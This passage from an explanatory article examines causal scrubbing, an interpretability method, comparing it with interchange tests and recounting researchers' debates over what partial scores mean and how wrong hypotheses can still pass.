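for swaps of any variable in the algorithm, including swaps that should change the answer. Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should leave the answer alone, so that $H_i(x) = H(x)$, and checks whether

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Loss}(N_i(x))\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Loss}(N(x))\big]$$

The earlier toy network answers "true" if either of two numbers exceeds 3. On the input (5, 2), an interchange test might give unit A its activation from (1, 9). Since neither 1 nor 2 exceeds 3, the algorithm's answer becomes "false", and the network's should too. Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that keep the algorithm's answer "true" here. It could give A its activation from an input like (8, 0), or change A and B together.

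Scrubbing never checks that changing a variable changes the output as predicted, so in that respect it is weaker than an interchange test. It is stricter in that it can give a unit different activations on the different routes it feeds, while an interchange test gives each unit one activation per run. It also resamples the parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out, which an interchange test usually lets the network recompute.

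Causal scrubbing and interchange tests can give opposite verdicts on the same hypothesis. Suppose unit B outputs a concept's value plus an arbitrary amount that varies between inputs, unit C reads that amount from B, and unit D subtracts it. The hypothesis that C is irrelevant is false, but it passes an interchange test that swaps B and lets C recompute, because C reads the new amount, D subtracts it, and every answer is still right. Causal scrubbing gives C a random input, so D subtracts the wrong amount and the hypothesis fails. Conversely, a hypothesis that treats hardly any swaps as harmless will do well under scrubbing, while an interchange test can still check what happens when its variables change.

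Scrubbing averages the loss over inputs, so an improvement on some can offset damage on others, whereas IIA counts each input as right or wrong. Since scrubbing never uses the algorithm's output, the algorithm can give a yes or no where the network gives a probability. Both methods measure only the final output, so neither directly checks that the intermediate values are right.

### What does a partial score mean?

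Redwood Research's team first took its low scores to mean that the explanations were seriously incomplete. Buck Shlegeris, a team member who co-wrote Redwood's post, later admitted not knowing what the score meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but with scores like 20% or 50%, Shlegeris could not tell whether an explanation was good enough to be useful or so wrong that it was worthless.

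In a later review of the work, Shlegeris was much more negative about the explanations, and thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of anything outside toy models. Shlegeris still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, and thought that its main contribution had been negative results about interpretability. These results helped persuade the team to leave the field.

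Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, welcomed causal scrubbing when it appeared but worried that its standard was too strict. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, he suggested that clumsy ablations might account for some of the performance an explanation fails to recover. Replacing an activation can disrupt the rescaling of the residual stream, bring in odd information from another input, or separate two heads whose outputs normally cancel. Shlegeris replied that he saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong.

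Shlegeris has the better of this as a matter of logic, since the hypothesis itself declared these replacements harmless. But the score can exaggerate how false a hypothesis is, and the bracket checker has a good example. One head answers "unbalanced" if it finds a problem at any position, and the scrub draws each position's activation from a different string. Suppose 2% of the activations that should signal "no problem here" actually contain a trace of one. With 40 positions, the chance that at least one does is

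$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 55\%$$

A claim that is right 98% of the time at each position would then make the network reject more than half of the balanced strings. Something like this happened in the real test, where the scrubbed network was heavily biased towards "unbalanced". Shlegeris is right that the researchers had missed something, but Nanda is also right that such a failure is a poor measure of how much they had understood.

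As a compromise, Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, suggested in the dialogue that researchers retrain the rest of the network, or fit a linear function, on top of the explanation before scoring it. This might show whether a poor score comes from information missing in the explanation or only from the network losing its calibration, but Greenblatt acknowledged that the approach has its own difficulties. A flexible enough correction could presumably supply some of the information the explanation left out.

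They also disagreed about how high a score needs to be. Greenblatt argued for about 99% on large language models. By his rough estimate, an explanation that covers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5. The missing 2% could therefore contain everything that made GPT-4 more capable, and perhaps more dangerous. A high score can hide such a large gap partly because of the scale. If guessing gives a loss of 10, the network has 2.1 and the scrubbed network has 2.6, the explanation recovers 94%, even though a far smaller model might also reach 2.6.

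Nanda found this argument compelling but didn't accept the threshold. He expects models to consist largely of dull rules of thumb that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% unattainable. He also thinks the important differences between models may come from a few places where the better one gets something right. His best example of an explained component was the head in GPT-2 small that suppresses repeated words. The explanation recovers 77% of that head's effect on ordinary text, and a more specific version recovers 30% to 40%. Shlegeris did not think 30% to 40% was enough for a complete explanation.

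Shlegeris proposed a test that would avoid an easy baseline. A researcher would pick a task that a large model does much better than a small one and look for an explanation that recovers 80% of the difference. Nanda was interested, but narrowed the goal to finding a small circuit that recovers that much. Shlegeris objected that even if few heads mattered, the researcher would still have to show what they do. Nanda agreed that an unlabelled circuit like those ACDC produces is not an explanation. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could carry out the full version with current methods.

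An explanation with a partial score can also be judged by its usefulness. Shlegeris suggested asking whether it helps to find inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. The explanation of the Mary-and-John circuit had already passed a modest test of this kind. It says that the model picks whichever name hasn't been repeated, so repeating the right name in an extra sentence should lead to errors. With the extra sentence, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The explanation therefore predicted a failure even though it preserved only 22% to 50% of the model's preference under scrubbing. The team admitted that they could have found these sentences without it.

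Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. Shlegeris reported little follow-up and suspected that people saw no use for a strict measure of faithfulness if faithful explanations were unattainable, although another commenter pointed to several uses of the method. Practical obstacles probably also discouraged adoption. Redwood's researchers advised others to write their own code from scratch, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* leaves out route-by-route tests, which it describes as often intractable. *ScrubID*, a tool for auditing circuits, supports causal scrubbing, but the results in its paper use only activation patching.

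In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda said he no longer expected interpretability to reverse-engineer models completely and saw it as one useful safety tool among several. An explanation that covers half of a behaviour may be enough for such a tool, provided that someone has checked which half it covers.

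## How causal scrubbing can pass a wrong hypothesis

A high score from causal scrubbing can also be misleading, because the method checks only one prediction of a hypothesis, and that prediction may be true even if the hypothesis is false. A Redwood researcher made this point in a 2023 comment and regretted having presented the method as a test of hypotheses.

The comment was a reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023), a study of the method's weaknesses. The researchers tried the method on small programs they had written themselves, so they knew the right explanation for each. Their first result was reassuring. One program adds four digits one at a time, and they wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order.

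Suppose the program starts by adding the first and second digits, but the hypothesis says it starts with the first and third. Under the hypothesis, the first partial sum on (1, 2, 3, 4) is 1 + 3 = 4, so causal scrubbing can replace its activation with the one from (2, 9, 2, 0), where the first and third digits also add up to 4. But the program's actual partial sum on that input is 11 instead of 3, which makes the total wrong. The average squared error was 0 for the correct order and 68.2 for shuffled labels. For other orders, it fell between these values and rose with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, because their sum is the same in either order.

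This case was favourable because the program never made mistakes, so no replacement could improve its answers. The data also contained every kind of input needed to tell the hypotheses apart.

### Features that agree in the data

In the earlier threshold example, the network answers "true" if $x_1$ or $x_2$ exceeds 3. The wrong claim that unit A checks whether $x_1$ exceeds 5 recovered 60% of the loss. It fell short of 100% only because the dataset included inputs where $x_1$ is 4 or 5. If we remove those inputs, the wrong claim recovers 100%, although the network has not changed.

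As Redwood Research acknowledge, this will happen whenever two features agree on the whole dataset, because both then permit exactly the same replacements.

A wrong hypothesis can pass even when the features disagree on some inputs. If $x_1$ is 4 or 5 in 2% of inputs and the other eight values are equally common, the wrong claim recovers 95%. But the scrubbed network is wrong on 96% of the inputs where $x_1$ is 4 or 5 and $x_2$ is at most 3. Researchers can help catch such errors by listing the most plausible rival features, counting the inputs on which they disagree, and scoring those inputs separately.

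*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) gives an example from a language model, though it used pruning rather than scrubbing. Pruning removes as much of a model as possible while keeping its performance on one task. Each prompt had one male and one female name, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can get the pronoun right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 did well on such prompts, but many of the resulting circuits had only the second rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The unpruned model got 81% of these same-gender prompts right, so it must have been using the first name.

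Adding same-gender prompts exposes the mistake. But wider data can only separate features that the researcher thinks to vary, and it also changes what is being tested, because a scrubbing hypothesis explains performance on a particular dataset. A more specific hypothesis can sometimes separate features without new data. If the hypothesis traces the information back to the second name alone, the algorithm can replace the first name separately, which would hurt performance if the network relies on the first name. This doesn't work for "exceeds 3" and "exceeds 5", because both depend on the same number.

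### Same function, different algorithm

A hypothesis may correctly describe what part of a network computes without describing how. If one node of the hypothesis represents a part that sorts lists, scrubbing gives the same result whichever sorting method that part uses. In the threshold example, a researcher could describe the entire network with a single node, "the larger number exceeds 3". This description is correct for every input and recovers 100%, but the network never computes which number is larger.

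Whether the hypothesis is wrong depends on how literally we read it. Scheurer and colleagues found the mistake easy to make when there is an obvious way to compute something. They point out that two algorithms can agree on all the test data but behave very differently on other inputs, so an explanation should reassure us only as much as the worst algorithm that fits it would.

Cross-layer transcoders have a similar problem. They are trained to replace parts of a model and reproduce its computation with features that people can interpret. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested them on a small network with a known circuit. The transcoders could represent a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step connections, which matched the network's behaviour but hid its intermediate steps.

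The remedy is to give each supposed step its own node. Suppose the hypothesis is that unit A outputs the larger number, unit D compares it with 3, and units B and C are irrelevant. Scrubbing can then replace A's activation on (8, 0) with its activation on (0, 8), because the larger number is 8 in both. But A actually computes whether $x_1$ exceeds 3, so the swap changes its result. The scrubbed error is 19.2%, and the hypothesis recovers only 29%. However many nodes the researcher adds, though, the test doesn't check how the network computes each one. More specific hypotheses also need more exact matches between inputs, which a dataset may not contain.

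### Errors that cancel

Scheurer and colleagues also found wrong hypotheses that pass even though they predict different outputs from the program's. One of their programs receives three digits from 0 to 9 and a last number that is either −1 or +1. It should add up all four, but its answer is always 2 too high, so its mean absolute error is 2. The wrong hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, which lets the algorithm take it from a random input:

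- In half of the runs, the new number equals the old one, and the error is still 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces +1. The answer falls by 2 and happens to be right, so the error is 0.
- In a quarter, +1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average is still 2. Shuffled labels give an error of 6, so the hypothesis recovers 100%.

In a simpler example, the program should report whether two bits differ, but it returns the first bit. The wrong hypothesis is that it returns the second. The error is 50% before and after scrubbing, which Scheurer and colleagues count as 100% recovered. But the error is also 50% with shuffled labels, so there is no performance to explain, and the formula for the percentage recovered divides zero by zero. The program with the offset is the better example because its error is much lower than with shuffled labels.

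Whether errors cancel also depends on the loss function. With squared error, the same replacements would raise the offset program's loss from 4 to 6, since an error of 4 counts as 16. That increase is noticeable, but shuffled labels would give a loss of about 56, so the hypothesis would still recover 96% of the gap between the shuffled and original losses.

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual examples, and report that Redwood's researchers had begun to do so. This check would expose the change in the offset program, where scrubbing changes the loss by 2 in half of the runs. But an output can still change without changing the loss on that example, because an answer that is 2 too high has the same absolute error as one that is 2 too low. Comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones detects such changes.

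Commenters on the post disagreed about whether that comparison is too strict. One argued that researchers often want to explain why a network does well on average, and that an explanation shouldn't be penalised for failing to reproduce random noise. Another replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may matter a lot on another. For example, a leftover memorised rule could be harmless in testing but ruin the network's answers on new inputs. The second argument is stronger if the explanation is meant to predict behaviour on new data. Reporting both measures takes hardly any extra computation.

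An interchange test, which compares the network's output with the hypothesised algorithm's on each input, would reject the hypothesis about the offset program. For example, when the first three digits add up to 10, the hypothesised algorithm outputs 10, but the program outputs 11 or 13. Interchange tests are not better in general, though. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compared three approaches, including causal scrubbing and interchange tests, and showed that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

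### Replacements that help the network

Redwood Research describe two more cases where an incomplete hypothesis scores too high because some of the replacements improve the network's performance.

**Ignored suppression.** A network may have a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, and other components that suppress it. On data where the rule always works, those components only make the network perform worse. In the Mary-and-John task, some heads copy the right name and others suppress it. Suppose the copying heads put the right name 4 points ahead of the wrong one, an undiscovered component adds 2, and the suppressing heads subtract 2, so the total lead is still 4.

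If the hypothesis is that only the copying heads matter, causal scrubbing takes every other component's activations from sentences with other names. This removes both the undiscovered component's help and the suppressing heads' harm, so the lead is still 4 and the hypothesis looks complete. Per-example losses don't reveal the problem, because the two effects cancel within every sentence. Adding the suppressing heads to the hypothesis reveals it, because the lead then falls to 2. If adding a real component lowers the score, the hypothesis is probably still missing something helpful.

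**Harmful noise.** Suppose two parts of a network add unwanted noise, $u$ and $v$, to its output. The variance of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(u+v) = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(v) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)$$

If $u$ and $v$ are always equal and each has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is 4. If the algorithm takes them from different inputs, their covariance is zero and the variance of the sum is only 2. With a squared-error loss, this lowers the scrubbed network's loss by 2, enough to hide a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis that raises the loss by 2.

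Redwood Research saw a similar effect in their bracket checker. One version of their hypothesis about the head that checks the running total recovered 77%. When they split the head's input at each position into several parts and took the parts from different strings, the score rose to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should be less likely to pass. Some of the activations contained an unwanted trace of "unbalanced", and mixing parts from several strings diluted it. A score that rises as the claims become more detailed is a warning sign. Researchers can check by again taking all the parts from the same input.

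**Hypotheses that contain the answers.** A hypothesis can also give the scrubbed network information that the original network lacks. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half with low stakes and half with high stakes. It has no information about the correct answers, so it guesses when the stakes are low and declines to answer when they are high. The hypothesis is that the model computes its guess for low-stakes questions and the correct answer for high-stakes ones.

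The algorithm can then replace a high-stakes question whose answer is "yes" with any low-stakes question on which the model guesses "yes". About half of the replacements are low-stakes questions, so the scrubbed model answers about half of the high-stakes questions, always correctly. If those questions are worth enough, it scores far better than the real model. Researchers who get a result well above 100% should therefore look for the source of the extra information.

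### Too few matches and too much computation

A hypothesis can also pass because the algorithm hardly tests it. As explained earlier, an input with no match in the dataset can only replace itself. Inputs with a few matches cause a milder version of the same problem, because the algorithm may draw the original input again. If a dataset has $N$ equally likely inputs that fall into $K$ groups of matching inputs, the average share of draws that return the original is

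$$\frac{K}{N}$$

With 10,000 texts in 4,000 groups, 40% of the draws change nothing, so a wrong claim will look better than it should. Researchers can avoid this by writing or generating new inputs with the required property, if they know how.

Exact matches are rare for continuous features, so testing them may require approximate matching, which can penalise a correct hypothesis. Suppose $x_1$ can be any number from 0 to 9, and the hypothesis is that A's output depends only on $x_1$. The values 2.9 and 3.1 nearly match, but replacing one with the other changes A's output because they lie on opposite sides of 3. Accepting only closer matches reduces such errors but leaves fewer replacements. Approximate matching also doesn't solve the problems caused by cancellation or by features that agree in the data.

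Redwood Research have experimented with a general version of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis specifies how likely each replacement is. Researchers could then search for good hypotheses by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. But it isn't clear how to combine two such hypotheses.

Computation is another limit, because the number of paths grows exponentially and even a small interpretation can be slow to test. An interpretation with ten layers of three nodes, each connected to all three nodes in the layer below, has only 30 nodes besides the output, but a single run visits the nodes in the bottom layer about 59,000 times ($3^{10}$). Researchers can save time by merging nodes, but this makes the hypothesis less specific and so more likely to pass.

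### An adversary who can add detail

Redwood Research's main proposal for catching incomplete hypotheses is to let an adversary add the details that change the score most. Each added detail rules out some replacements, so the scrubbed network keeps more of its real structure. In the Mary-and-John example, the adversary would add the suppressing heads, reducing the lead from 4 to 2. In the bracket checker, the adversary would require all parts of an activation to come from the same string, which would bring the score back to 77%. For the yes-or-no questions, the adversary would allow replacements only between questions with the same stakes.

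But adding detail doesn't reveal the cancellation in the offset program. In any group of inputs, a random replacement is as likely to raise the last number as to lower it, so the mean error stays at 2 no matter how finely the adversary divides the inputs. A more powerful adversary could choose the replacements directly and give every input a last number of +1. The error would then be 2 for half of the inputs and 4 for the rest, an average of 3, and the hypothesis would recover 75%.

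In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of its authors expected that checking the worst permitted replacements would catch the post's main examples, but suspected that it would give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. This check can also reject a correct hypothesis. If irrelevant parts of the network add a little random noise, the worst of 1,000 draws will typically be more than three standard deviations from the average. One commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* works on a team that uses an adversary to choose which components to switch off. The adversary makes one choice for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't exploit the noise on each input separately.

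Searching for harmful replacements also makes it harder to estimate how common they are. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) solves this by weighting the results. Suppose 1% of the permitted replacements are harmful, and a researcher draws half of the tests from suspected failures, all real, and half from the full set. About 50.5% of the tests then show damage. Counting each test that shows damage as about 0.02 tests and every other test as 2 gives the correct estimate of 1%.

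Asiaee also provides confidence bounds that remain valid even if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops early. The bounds apply only to the chosen score and mix of replacements. For the offset program, a researcher could use them to estimate very precisely that the mean error is 2 and still not learn that the hypothesis is wrong.

An adversary restricted to the same dataset can't show that the claim about numbers above 5 is wrong if the data contain no 4s or 5s. Such an adversary also won't reject the hypothesis that the network checks whether the larger number exceeds 3, because adding correct details about the network leaves its performance unchanged. The adversary's details may also require dividing the network into parts that don't fit the original hypothesis, and Redwood Research had no general way to combine the two.
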